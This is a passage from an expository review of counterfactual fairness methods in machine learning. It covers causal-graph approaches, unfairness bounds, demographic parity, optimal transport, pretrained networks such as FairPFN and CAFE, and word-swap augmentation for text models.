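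A partially directed graph is then as good as the full graph for choosing safe features. If sex affects both occupation and working hours, the modeller leaves both out, whichever affects the other. To make counterfactual copies, the modeller would need to know the direction of that effect and the equations. The result also assumes no hidden confounders and no selection into the data.

Leaving out the descendants can greatly reduce accuracy. Zuo, Liu and colleagues simulated data from 100 random graphs of each size and measured unfairness as the average change in a person's prediction when A changed.

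| Features used | RMSE, 10 variables | Unfairness | RMSE, 40 variables | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.621 | 0.288 | 0.600 | 0.095 |
| all except A | 0.637 | 0.200 | 0.601 | 0.075 |
| definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 1.031 | 0.023 | 0.755 | 0.009 |
| non-descendants in the true graph | 1.065 | 0 | 0.766 | 0 |
| definite non-descendants | 1.137 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |

With 10 variables, using only definite non-descendants raised the error by 83%. Most of that increase came from dropping descendants rather than from uncertainty about the graph, since dropping every descendant in the true graph would still have raised the error by 71%. The results varied a lot around these averages because in about a tenth of the graphs almost every feature was a descendant. The researchers derived each partially directed graph from the true one, so the results don't reflect any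 mistakes a discovery algorithm might make.

On real data, the loss of accuracy was small. Zuo, Liu and colleagues predicted the mathematics grades of 395 school students, with sex as the protected attribute. The learned graph had only four descendants of sex: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. Dropping them raised the RMSE from 3.49 to 3.51. The measured unfairness was zero, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers generated the counterfactual data from the same learned graph. With so few students, the algorithm could easily have missed weak effects of sex on other features.

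Zuo, Liu and colleagues accept that a fair predictor could sometimes use descendants if their effects cancelled out, as in the red car example. They don't pursue this case because it depends on the structural equations, and each candidate graph would need its own set of equations.

### Bounds on a person's unfairness

The next group of methods keeps the descendants and calculates how unfair a prediction could be. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, assume that the modeller knows the graph, with no hidden confounders, but not the equations. They show that the effect of changing A is unidentifiable if what we know about a person includes a descendant of A that influences the prediction, because we don't know what value that feature would have had if A were different. They therefore try every value it could have taken and report the highest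 and lowest results.

Suppose A affects whether people own their home, and a lender's model uses both A and home ownership. For people with A = 1, it approves 70% of homeowners and 40% of renters. For people with A = 0, it approves 60% of homeowners and 30% of renters. If a renter with A = 0 had instead had A = 1, her chance of approval would have been 40% as a renter or 70% as a homeowner, so it would have risen by between 10 and 40 percentage points. For a homeowner with A = 0, the change would have been between −20 and +10 points.

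To reach a verdict, the auditor chooses a tolerance τ, say 5 points. There are three possible results:

- If the whole range lies between −τ and τ, the model is fair to people with that record.
- If the whole range lies above τ or below −τ, the model is unfair to them.
- In any other case, the data and the graph do not settle the question.

The lender's model is unfair to the renter whatever the equations are. For the homeowner, the auditor cannot tell.

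These bounds can be wider than necessary. With the ownership rates from the earlier example, 50% for A = 0 and 70% for A = 1, at least 40% of the renters with A = 0 would have been homeowners with A = 1. Their average chance of approval would then have been at least 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%, so the renter's range narrows to between 22 and 40 points. The same reasoning narrows the homeowner's range to between −8 and +10 points, so the homeowner's case is still undecided.

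*Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the bounds to partially directed graphs. If a person's record includes k possible descendants of A, at most 2ᵏ combinations of these could be the real descendants. Su and colleagues calculate bounds for each combination and take the extremes. This requires only the part of the graph around A, so it is much less work than going through every candidate graph.

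Both teams tested their bounds on simulated data for which they knew the true effect. The table shows the results for four types of record in each study. The two studies used different data, so the widths of the bounds are not directly comparable.

| Record | True effect, graph known | Bounds | True effect, graph partly known | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.105 to 0.399 | 0.186 | 0.173 to 0.446 |
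| 2 | 0.467 | 0.177 to 0.471 | −0.055 | −0.098 to 0.188 |
| 3 | −0.038 | −0.082 to 0.147 | 0.211 | −0.023 to 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.145 to 0.374 | 0.146 | −0.102 to 0.197 |

The bounds contain the true effect in every case. With a tolerance of 0.05, Wu, Zhang and Wu's bounds show unfairness in three cases out of four, but Su and colleagues' bounds show it in only one. In Su and colleagues' third case, changing A would alter the chance of a positive decision by 21 percentage points, yet the bounds include zero.

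Both teams also use the bounds to repair an existing classifier. They change some of its decisions at random, choosing probabilities that lose as little accuracy as possible while keeping every range within the tolerance. This limits how much the classifier can use descendants of A. With a tolerance of 5 points in the home ownership example, the approval rates for homeowners and renters with A = 1 could differ by at most 10 points. This is twice the tolerance, like the limit on the weight on income in the example with two models.

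On the Adult data, Wu, Zhang and Wu's repaired logistic regression was 69.5% accurate, compared with 77.2% for the original and 66.9% for a model that used only non-descendants, so keeping the descendants added only 2.6 percentage points. They also tested a predictor that relied on additive errors, as Fair Add does. It was 73.9% accurate, but for two of the four types of record they report, changing sex was certain to reverse its decision. They had reduced every variable to two values, which suits additive errors badly, so such predictors probably do better elsewhere.

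Su and colleagues report smaller losses in accuracy. On Adult, accuracy fell from 78.7% without any fairness constraint to 75.3% with their repaired classifier, and measured unfairness fell from 0.193 to 0.043. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.2% and unfairness from 0.232 to 0.048. However, nobody knows the true graph for either dataset, so they picked one at random from the candidates and treated it as true. A model limited to definite non-descendants should have shown zero unfairness, but it measured 0.097 on Adult and 0.188 on COMPAS. Estimation errors therefore probably explain part of the differences between methods.

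Rho and colleagues, who audited COMPAS without limiting the strength of hidden confounding, calculate their ranges differently, by sampling possible models. The sampling relies on their proof that, if all the observed variables are categorical, each hidden variable can be replaced with one that has a limited number of values, without changing the data distributions or fairness values the model can produce. For four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough.

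The intervals contained the true effects in a simulation with 50,000 records, but some of the COMPAS intervals were very wide. For age, the interval for the spurious effect, the part that comes from common causes, spanned about 42 percentage points, which Rho and colleagues call too wide to support any causal conclusion. The interval for the indirect effect ran from about −10 to +10 points, so even its direction was unknown. Because the intervals cover only 95% of the samples, an auditor who wants the worst case would have to use the full range.

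None of these bounds provides a counterfactual copy, because the auditor can calculate both ends of the renter's range without learning whether she would have owned a home.

### Sorting variables into groups

Drawing even a partial graph is hard when there are dozens of variables. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template called the standard fairness model, which has four parts: the protected attribute, the outcome, the confounders and the mediators. The modeller classes every other variable as a confounder or a mediator and judges whether hidden confounding exists between the four parts, but doesn't need to know the arrows within each group. For COMPAS, age and sex count as confounders of race, and juvenile and prior offences count as mediators.

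Without hidden confounding between the groups, this is enough to calculate average effects. Writing C for the confounders and M for the mediators, the direct effect of changing A from a to a′ is

Σ [P(y | a′, c, m) − P(y | a, c, m)] P(m | a, c) P(c),

where the sum runs over all values of c and m. With no confounders and the department as the mediator, this is the calculation that gave a direct effect of 7 points in the Berkeley example.

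The template does not identify what would have happened to one applicant, so making counterfactual copies would still require the structural equations. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes this as a general problem, because observational data alone are less likely to identify an effect the more fine-grained it is.

How variables are sorted into confounders and mediators can also determine the conclusion. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents software that calculates these effects automatically and illustrates it with two analyses of the Adult data. The first treats education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator. Women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect of gender accounts for about 16 of those points.

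The second analysis treats relationship status and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators. The gap is about 17 points, but 97% of it now counts as spurious. Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial discrimination.

That conclusion depends on treating relationship status as a confounder, which it almost certainly is not. The column's values include "husband" and "wife", and being a wife does not cause a person to be a woman. If relationship status were a mediator, most of the gap would probably count as an effect of gender. The template requires few judgements, so a single wrong one can change the result completely.

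### Fairness on average

Some methods give up the individual criterion to keep the descendants of A as inputs. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) use interventional fairness instead. The modeller first lists the features that are acceptable grounds for a decision, such as strength for a construction job. When interventions hold these features fixed and set A, the predictions must have the same distribution for every value of A. Zuo, Li and colleagues train a predictor on all the features and penalise any difference between these distributions, which they can sometimes calculate from a partially directed graph.

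This criterion is weaker because it compares populations rather than individuals. Two equations for income fitted the same data, and the predictor X − 2A + 1 was fair to individuals under one but unfair to almost everyone under the other. Under both equations, its predictions have the same distribution whichever value A is set to. There are no acceptable features to hold fixed in this example, so the predictor is interventionally fair in both cases. The modeller does not need the equations because the criterion ignores what happens to each person.

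Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, aims for the same criterion using a graph whose nodes are clusters of variables. In an example about hiring for physical work, one cluster contains gender and nationality, another two physical test scores, and another two medical results. An arrow between clusters means that at least one variable in the first affects at least one in the second. A discovery algorithm needs far fewer statistical tests to find these arrows than to find the arrows between individual variables.

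The method then works as follows:

1. Learn a partially directed graph over the clusters.
2. List the sets of clusters that might be direct causes of A, adding others where necessary to remove confounding.
3. For each set, reweight the data to estimate how the predictions would be distributed if an intervention changed A.
4. Train the predictor with a penalty on the largest difference found for any of the sets.

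The modeller must choose clusters that do not affect each other in a circle, and must assume that there are no hidden confounders.

In linear simulations with 45 variables in 15 clusters, Chikahara's method had an average unfairness of 0.020, compared with 0.040 for the method from Zuo, Li and colleagues. The two methods had almost the same prediction error. Results varied so much among the 20 datasets that the difference in unfairness could be due to chance. On the German credit data, unfairness fell from 0.173 to 0.065 with almost no loss of accuracy, although the measurement relied on a causal graph from earlier research.

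Neither method makes counterfactual copies. If A has no causes in the graph and there are no hidden confounders, setting A to a by intervention gives the same distribution of predictions as selecting the people who already have A = a. If the modeller also lists no acceptable features, interventional fairness is the same condition as demographic parity, which doesn't require a graph.

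## Can the causal model be skipped altogether?

Nobody would need a causal model if demographic parity, which requires no graph, were an adequate substitute for counterfactual fairness. Two researchers have argued for something close to that substitution. Others match people across groups by rank, train a network to generate counterfactual copies without a graph, or use a network pretrained on huge numbers of simulated causal models. None of these methods requires the user to supply a full causal model, but each replaces it with an assumption that is easy to overlook.

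### Is demographic parity enough?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are "basically equivalent". They first prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background variables are independent of the protected attribute A. Silva accepts this for the simplest models, in which the predictor depends only on those background variables. The dispute is about the converse, which Rosenblatt and Witter prove like this:

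1. Start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity.
2. Treat each person's prediction as their background variable, U.
3. Demographic parity makes this U independent of A, as a background variable should be.
4. Build a new predictor that simply reports U. An intervention on A cannot change a background variable, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

The proof applies to the earlier lender, which approved the best 30% of credit risks in one group and a random 30% in the other. Step 2 treats "approved" as a trait that a person would keep in either group. But a very reliable borrower rejected in the random draw would have been approved in the first group, so the lender's decision did depend on A.

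Silva places the error in step 2. The lender calculates its decision from A and X, so the decision still changes when A does, even if it is called a background variable.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the converse fails if somebody has already specified the causal model. They assume they have only the predictor and can build any causal model they like. They therefore claim only that some model exists under which the predictor is fair, which is much weaker than their title. Silva points out that an adversary could instead pick a model that explains the data but makes the same predictor unfair.

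One of his counterexamples shows how. Suppose test scores are normally distributed, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 when A = 0, and an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 when A = 1. The predictor reports how many standard deviations a student is above their own group's average:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

Predictions have a standard normal distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. A student with A = 0 and a score of 70 gets a prediction of 1. Her prediction with A = 1 would depend on ρ, again the unobservable correlation between a person's values in the two worlds. If a person's scores in the two worlds are jointly normal, that prediction has mean ρ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), or 0.6 and 0.8 when ρ = 0.6. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1.

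The criteria do coincide under stronger assumptions. Silva considers an equation such as X = A + U, where A is independent of U and each person has the same U in both worlds. A linear predictor that satisfies demographic parity must then cancel A's contribution to X, which leaves a function of U. Even with such an equation, the form of the predictor matters. In the earlier income example, X = 2A + U, a predictor could output X when A = 0 and 2 − X when A = 1. Its predictions would then be U in one group and −U in the other. These have the same distribution, but changing a person's A would reverse the sign of their prediction. Demographic parity guarantees counterfactual fairness here only for predictors that never fall as X rises within a group.

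Rosenblatt and Witter also compare methods on the law school data. Two of the methods adjust the predictions of an ordinary model to satisfy demographic parity, with no causal model. One rescales predictions so that every group has the same average and spread. The other finds each student's rank within their group and gives them the prediction at that rank in the whole population. They test whether predictions differ systematically between the four groups formed by race and sex.

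| Predictor | RMSE | Passes the parity test |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.881 | no |
| Fair Add | 0.908 | no |
| Rescaling within groups | 0.919 | yes |
| Ranks within groups | 0.921 | yes |
| Fair K | 0.936 | yes |

The two simple methods pass the test and make smaller errors than Fair K. A method that has to meet only the group condition is less constrained and can therefore be more accurate, so these results aren't evidence that the criteria are equivalent.

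Fair Add's failure to satisfy demographic parity is still evidence against its additive equations, at least as Rosenblatt and Witter fitted them. The equations imply that the residuals are independent of race and sex, so Fair Add's predictions should satisfy demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues note in their supplement that data can falsify this implication. Demographic parity is therefore useful for checking a causal model, even though it can't replace one.

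The methods also rank students in the same group very differently. Rosenblatt and Witter find it surprising that Fair K and the two simple methods disagree when all three are fair by their definitions. But in their proof each predictor has its own background variable, so all three can count as fair even if they disagree about everyone. They suggest that a fair predictor should preserve the order of people within each group. Silva thinks this idea deserves further study but finds it unclear which original ordering a predictor should preserve.

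### Matching people by rank

The rank method can also produce counterfactual copies. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the rule for one feature, which is to find the person's rank in their own group and then assign them the value at the same rank in the other group.

Suppose five people with A = 0 earn 20, 24, 30, 36 and 40 thousand dollars, and five with A = 1 earn 22, 30, 40, 52 and 66. The group averages are 30 and 42, so a modeller who assumed an additive effect would add 12 to everyone's income.

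| Income with A = 0 | Copy by rank | Copy by adding 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 32 |
| 24 | 30 | 36 |
| 30 | 40 | 42 |
| 36 | 52 | 48 |
| 40 | 66 | 52 |

This is the simplest case of optimal transport, which pairs members of two groups so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. Pairing by rank gives a sum of squared differences of 1,072. Swapping the copies of the two lowest earners would raise it to 1,136.

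The pairing with the smallest total distance is not guaranteed to match people with their true copies. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that matching by rank finds the true copies under two conditions. Each variable must have a single background number, and the variable must always rise as that number rises. These conditions are weaker than assuming additive errors, because they allow A to raise high incomes by more than low ones, as in the table. They still exclude any equation that reverses people's ranks, and this assumption cannot be tested with data on A and income.

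Zhang and colleagues apply this to a programme that decides each week whether a patient taking opioids gets a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor. They match a patient's first pain score by rank, then match each later score among patients with the same earlier scores and treatment. The order of events supplies part of the causal graph.

With several features and no known causal order, transport can go wrong even if every equation preserves ranks. Suppose training, X₁, has a standard normal distribution that A doesn't affect. Employers reward training when A = 0, so pay is X₂ = X₁ + U₂, but ignore it when A = 1, so pay is X₂ = U₂, where U₂ is also standard normal. A person with A = 0 and values of 2 for both training and pay has U₂ = 0, so their true copy has training of 2 and pay of 0. The transport map that turns the first group's records into the second's with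 the smallest average squared change gives them training of 1.79 and pay of 0.89. It changes training, which A doesn't affect, and misses nearly half of the drop in pay.

Someone who knew that training comes before pay could avoid this by matching pay by rank among people with the same training. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* describes a method by Plečko and Meinshausen that uses a graph in a similar way. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends rank preservation to several dimensions at once, within a model whose causes are given. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) finds a case in a linear model with normal errors where transport gives the true copy. The method takes a person's distance from their group's average, rescales it by the ratio of the groups' spreads, and adds it to the other group's average. This works if A affects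 only averages and overall spread, but not if A changes how features are related, as it does with training and pay.

Transport also needs the true copies of one group to have the same distribution as the real members of the other. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) states a condition that ensures this and describes it as almost always satisfied in fairness problems. The reasons Fawkes and colleagues gave in criticizing ignorability make that claim hard to accept for law school applicants or for race.

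### Demographic parity among people with the same ability

The lender in the earlier example satisfied demographic parity while treating reliable borrowers differently in the two groups. An obvious fix is to require parity among equally reliable people. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, May 2026) proves that a version of counterfactual fairness is equivalent to this requirement.

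In their example, a student has some ability K that is independent of sex, A. Ability, sex and chance together determine coursework, X, and coursework determines next year's grade. The researchers assume that a student's coursework and sex reveal K exactly. They then define the counterfactual in three steps:

1. Work out the student's ability, k, from their record.
2. Set A to a′ and draw new coursework at random from the distribution for students with ability k and attribute a′.
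3. Give the new coursework and a′ to the predictor.

The draw in step 2 depends only on k and a′. The resulting predictions therefore have the same distribution as those for real students with ability k and attribute a′. Counterfactual fairness becomes

P(Ŷ | K = k, A = a) = P(Ŷ | K = k, A = a′)

for every level of ability k, which is demographic parity within each level.

This leads to a simple formula for the most accurate fair predictor. Suppose an ordinary model predicts a grade of 70 for a woman, which puts her at the 80th percentile of women with her ability. If the 80th percentile for men with that ability is 76 and the groups are the same size, her fair prediction is the average, 73. Few students have exactly the same ability, so the method groups them into ability intervals. The guaranteed limit on unfairness falls roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving the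 limit takes about eight times as many records.

A simulation shows why parity in the whole population isn't enough for counterfactual fairness. Ability, K, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and X is K plus noise in one group and −K plus noise in the other. The most able students have the highest values of X in the first group and the lowest in the second, so matching by overall rank pairs the most able with the least able. A method that matched students this way achieved overall parity but left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. Parity within levels of ability removed all of it but led to a larger error.

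The result depends on drawing new noise. In the usual definition, a student who slept badly before an exam also slept badly in the counterfactual world. Here the noise is redrawn for the copy, so even a counterfactual that leaves A unchanged can give a different prediction. Generali Lince and colleagues want this because they regard the noise as outside disturbance, such as a distracting neighbour. But one of their examples of noise is how well a student handles stress, which sounds more like a lasting trait. If calm students did best in one group and worst in the other, individual predictions could change a lot while the distributions at each level of ability stayed the same.

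The choice of K therefore determines how much of a person the comparison holds fixed. The criterion would be demographic parity if K were empty and the original definition if K contained all the background variables. The user has to say what K is and how to recover it from a record, but doesn't have to write down every equation.

The researchers estimated K on the law school data, with race as the attribute, once with the causal model behind Fair K and once with a neural network. The table gives each method's error and unfairness as a multiple of the ordinary model's.

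| Estimate of K | Method | Error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| causal model | Fair K | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
| causal model | overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| causal model | parity within levels of K | 1.054 | 0.009 |
| neural network | Fair K | 1.003 | 0.4 |
| neural network | overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| neural network | parity within levels of K | 1.002 | 0.2 |

Parity within levels removed 99% of the measured unfairness with one estimate of K and 80% with the other. The unfairness score also depends on the estimate of K, so neither figure shows how fair the predictions really are. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist if their causal model is wrong or K is poorly estimated.

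### CLAIRE: learning to make copies without a graph

Ma and colleagues, whose salary example showed the damage that a reversed arrow can do, developed a method called CLAIRE for cases where nobody knows the graph. It has two stages. The first trains a generator of counterfactual copies:

1. An encoder network compresses a person's features and outcome into a short list of numbers, called an embedding.
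2. A decoder network rebuilds the record from the embedding and the person's value of A.
3. A penalty pushes the embeddings to have the same distribution in every group. One version, CLAIRE-M, compares the distributions directly. The other, CLAIRE-A, trains a rival network to guess A from the embedding and trains the encoder to defeat it.
4. To make a copy, the method keeps the embedding and gives the decoder another value of A. It repeats this with several samples of the embedding (20 in the experiments) and averages the results.

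Unlike the generators that start from a graph, this one doesn't require specifying which features descend from A, because its decoder can change any feature.

The second stage trains the predictor, which first converts the features into an internal representation. A fairness constraint penalises any difference between the representation of a real record and those of its copies. An invariance penalty is meant to discard features that merely correlate with the outcome, by encouraging representations for which the same prediction rule works best in every group. In the salary example, people with the same education have the same average salary whatever their race, but people with the same type of car do not, so the penalty should favour education over cars.

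Instead of a graph, CLAIRE assumes that nothing in the model causes A and that the outcome's relationship with its direct causes is stable across groups, while its relationship with other features may vary. The second assumption fails if employers pay equally educated people differently because of their race. The relationship between education and salary then varies between groups, and the penalty may discard education even though it is a direct cause of salary. Such direct discrimination in the recorded outcome is one of the main reasons for wanting a fair predictor.

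The generator's embedding also needn't preserve what is particular to a person, because many embeddings can have the same distribution in every group. The encoder doesn't take A as input, so if a member of one group with a high U and a member of the other with a low U have the same features and outcomes, it must give both the same embedding, and therefore the same copies.

Ma and colleagues still report strong results. The table shows some of them, with race as the attribute and unfairness again measured as the distance between the distributions of predictions.

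| Predictor | Law school RMSE | Unfairness | Adult accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.952 | 0 | 74.5% | 0 |
| All variables | 0.896 | 65.7 | 81.5% | 5.22 |
| All except A | 0.909 | 10.1 | 80.9% | 1.98 |
| Background variables and non-descendants | 0.932 | 0.019 | 74.5% | 0.025 |
| CLAIRE-A | 0.910 | 0.018 | 78.0% | 0.023 |

On the law school data, CLAIRE was about as accurate as a model that leaves out race, yet almost perfectly fair. This is surprising because its predictor uses only GPA and LSAT scores, and race affects both in the causal model that the researchers used to measure fairness. With three racial groups, a weighted sum of the two scores generally can't cancel all of race's effects on them. A neural network isn't limited to weighted sums, but I would want to see the result replicated before relying on it.

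The unfairness scores for both datasets come from causal models in earlier papers, which Ma and colleagues treat as true. The scores therefore show that CLAIRE agrees with those models, although it does not use them. In the researchers' own simulation, where they knew the true copies, CLAIRE-A's unfairness was 2.58, which was better than the 3.07 of a predictor built on the true graph but still far from zero.

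Ma and colleagues write that it is "in principle impossible to achieve counterfactual fairness without any causal model" and describe their work as an initial exploration under general assumptions.

### Networks that have seen many causal models

A prior-data fitted network is a neural network trained once, on a very large number of simulated datasets. It can then make predictions on a new dataset without further training. TabPFN, the best-known example, was trained on datasets generated by random causal models. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu and Khalil (2026) found that TabPFN's improvements in fairness were moderate and inconsistent, and they call causal pretraining "helpful but insufficient".

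Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, therefore trained a network specifically to remove the effects of a protected attribute. They used about 1.5 million simulated causal models. For each one, the training works like this:

1. Generate a random causal model in which A has two values and no causes.
2. Use it to simulate a dataset of people, including A's effects on features and outcomes.
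3. Remove every arrow that leaves A and simulate the outcomes again, to get the "fair" outcomes.
4. Show the network part of the original dataset, then ask it to predict the fair outcomes of the remaining people from their original records.

With a real dataset, the network cannot know which causal model produced it. Its training teaches it to approximate an average over all the possibilities:

p(fair outcome | record, data) ∝ Σ p(fair outcome | record, model) × p(data | model) × p(model),

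where the sum runs over causal models (strictly, it is an integral). A model counts for more if it explains the data well and if the simulator generates models like it often. The network never lists the models or calculates the sum. It learns to give roughly the right answer because that minimises its average error across the simulations.

Suppose two models remain plausible, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a person's fair risk of default is 0.2 under the first and 0.4 under the second. The weighted average is 0.25, which is not the fair risk under either model. Russell and colleagues rejected averaging for the related reason that the result can be very unfair to someone under every model considered. More data may not help, because if the models fit equally well, the weights reflect only how often the simulator produced each kind of model.

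Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 simulated datasets. On 40% of them, no other method was both fairer and more accurate, even though some of those methods had the true causal quantities. The average effect of A on FairPFN's predictions usually stayed within 0.2 of zero, and the largest errors came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 records. On the law school and Adult data, the average effect was below 0.01. No individual's predicted probability changed by more than 0.05 on the law school data or 0.2 on Adult. The results on these two datasets depend on assumed causal graphs, as CLAIRE's do. Robertson and colleagues also tried a pretrained version of CLAIRE on Adult and saw little improvement over a method designed for group fairness.

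FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier on simulated data in which A did have causes, and a user who didn't know about those causes would have no reason to distrust it. It also handles only one attribute at a time. When it removed the effect of race from the law school predictions, their correlation with sex increased.

CAFE, which Han and colleagues released in September 2026, returns a probability distribution over a person's counterfactual outcome rather than a fair prediction, so it could in principle supply counterfactual copies for data augmentation. Han and colleagues trained it on simulated people whose actual and counterfactual outcomes they knew, because they could rerun each causal model with the same noise.

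Han and colleagues illustrate this with three standard normal variables, which we can call A, X and Y. Each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Six causal graphs fit the data equally well, one for each order in which the variables could affect one another. If somebody's A were raised by 1, their Y would

- stay the same in three of the graphs, where Y comes before A;
- rise by 1/2 in two of them;
- rise by 1/3 in the remaining one.

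If the six graphs are equally plausible beforehand, the correct probabilities for these results are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. CAFE came close to these with 1,000 records. The error in its average prediction was 0.09, compared with 0.46 for 50 records.

Someone who knows that nothing causes A can remove this uncertainty, because only two of the six graphs put A first, and Y rises by 1/2 in both. CAFE takes a dataset, a person's record and the new value of A as inputs, but not causal knowledge like this. Its answer can therefore be worse because it leaves out causal knowledge that everyone agrees on.

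CAFE's simulated models have no hidden variables and only additive, independent noise. It had the smallest error on six of the seven simulated benchmark datasets that meet these assumptions. Two further tests used simulators that break these assumptions. One models a factory line with 104 unobserved variables, and the task was to predict whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. CAFE was right at least 97.9% of the time. The other simulates grapes harvested at a different time, and CAFE's average error was 2.0% for sugar and 0.7% for acidity.

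These tests show that CAFE can recover counterfactuals in several simulated systems, including some that break its assumptions. Whether it can do so for people depends on how closely they resemble those systems. In the income example, the borrower's copy earned 2.5 under the equation that adds U and 1.5 under the one that reverses ranks. CAFE's assumptions exclude the second equation, so if CAFE learned that A affects income, its distribution should narrow around 2.5 with more records, even if the true answer were 1.5.

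## Does swapping words or editing images avoid the problem?

Swapping words or editing images can still produce the wrong counterfactual copy, although it looks much easier than making one from a table. People can replace "she" with "he" in a biography, put another name on a CV, or ask an image generator for a man's face instead of a woman's without writing a structural equation.

### What a swap leaves behind

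Take this short CV:

> Laura Hill. BA in economics from a women's college, where she captained the rowing club. Analyst, 2012–2017. Career break to look after two children, 2017–2019. Senior analyst since 2019.

Changing "Laura" to "Liam" and "she" to "he" produces a man who went to a women's college. An editor would notice that and change the college, but would have to decide how selective the new one should be. The career break is harder to spot because a man could have taken one too. Yet fathers take such breaks less often than mothers, so Liam might have worked through those two years and become a senior analyst sooner. The swap also keeps Laura's rowing, which Liam might never have taken up.

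Which details should change depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether its screening software reacts to a woman's name should change the name and pronouns and little else. Counterfactual fairness requires changing everything that Laura's sex affected, by as much as her sex affected it. Someone who thinks it fair to reward experience regardless of how people got it would keep the career break and change everything else her sex affected. A language model can make any of these edits, but the second and third require the same causal knowledge as editing a table of data.

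Training on CVs with swapped names therefore has the same limit as attribute flipping. The model can learn to ignore names and still penalise the career break.

### Swapping identity words in comments

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) presents an early version of counterfactual fairness for text. It examines a classifier that estimates how likely an online comment is to be toxic. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" a score of 2%, because words like "gay" appear relatively often in the toxic comments it was trained on.

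Let Φ(x) be the set of comments we get by swapping identity words in comment x. A classifier f is fair, within a tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every comment x and every x′ in Φ(x).

This definition has no background variables or explicit causal graph. Garg and colleagues point out that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. Changing only the words is reasonable for a sentence like "Some people are gay", because it doesn't describe a particular person whose schooling or career would have been different with another identity.

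They compared three training methods:

- Blindness replaces every identity word with the same placeholder.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped comments to the training data with their original labels.
- Logit pairing adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for any difference between the model's raw scores for a comment and its swapped version.

The table shows the average gap between the predictions for a non-toxic comment and its swapped versions, followed by the scores for the two example sentences.

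| Method | Gap, words used in training | Gap, other identity words | "…are gay" | "…are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| blindness | 0 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Augmentation reduced the gap least, and on a separate set of simple non-toxic sentences built from templates, it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. Logit pairing almost closed the gap for words used in training, but none of the methods helped much with new words. Overall performance at separating toxic from non-toxic comments barely changed.

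Sometimes a swap should change the label. "That's so gay" is a common insult online and "That's so straight" is not, so the swapped copy is mislabeled if it keeps the original label. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. Of 83 comments that the ordinary model classified correctly and the model with λ = 5 got wrong, they judged 27 to be of this kind. They also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer such cases. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had learned to treat identity words as near-synonyms everywhere.

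A swap can also leave a related feature of the text unbalanced. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?*, distinguish comments directed at a group ("Seeking transgender rights is extreme") from comments that describe something about it ("Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists"). The mix of the two differs between groups, so a model trained only on identity swaps may stop using whether a comment is an attack, which it needs to label comments correctly. Varying both features in the training sentences raised accuracy by 2–7% across identity groups, but someone first had to identify the second feature and decide that it should affect the label.

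### Gender swaps for language models

Researchers also use word swapping to reduce gender stereotypes in language models. They copy a collection of text, swap gendered words in the copy using a list of pairs, and train the model further on the result, usually together with the original text. "Doctor" then appears near "she" as often as near "he".

Swapping words from a list produces clumsy copies of the original text. "Her" can become either "him" or "his", depending on its role in the sentence. In German, making "die neue Beraterin" (the new consultant, a woman) masculine requires changing both the article and the noun. Some results are grammatical but implausible, such as "He gave birth in March". In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue that such copies differ too much from ordinary text,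 and that training on them makes a model worse at language.

Their method, Context-CDA, adds two steps to the usual procedure:

1. Swap the gendered words in a collection of news commentary.
2. Ask a larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rephrase each sentence with more context.
3. Measure how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning of each new sentence, and discard the most uncertain 30%.
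4. Train the smaller model on the rest.

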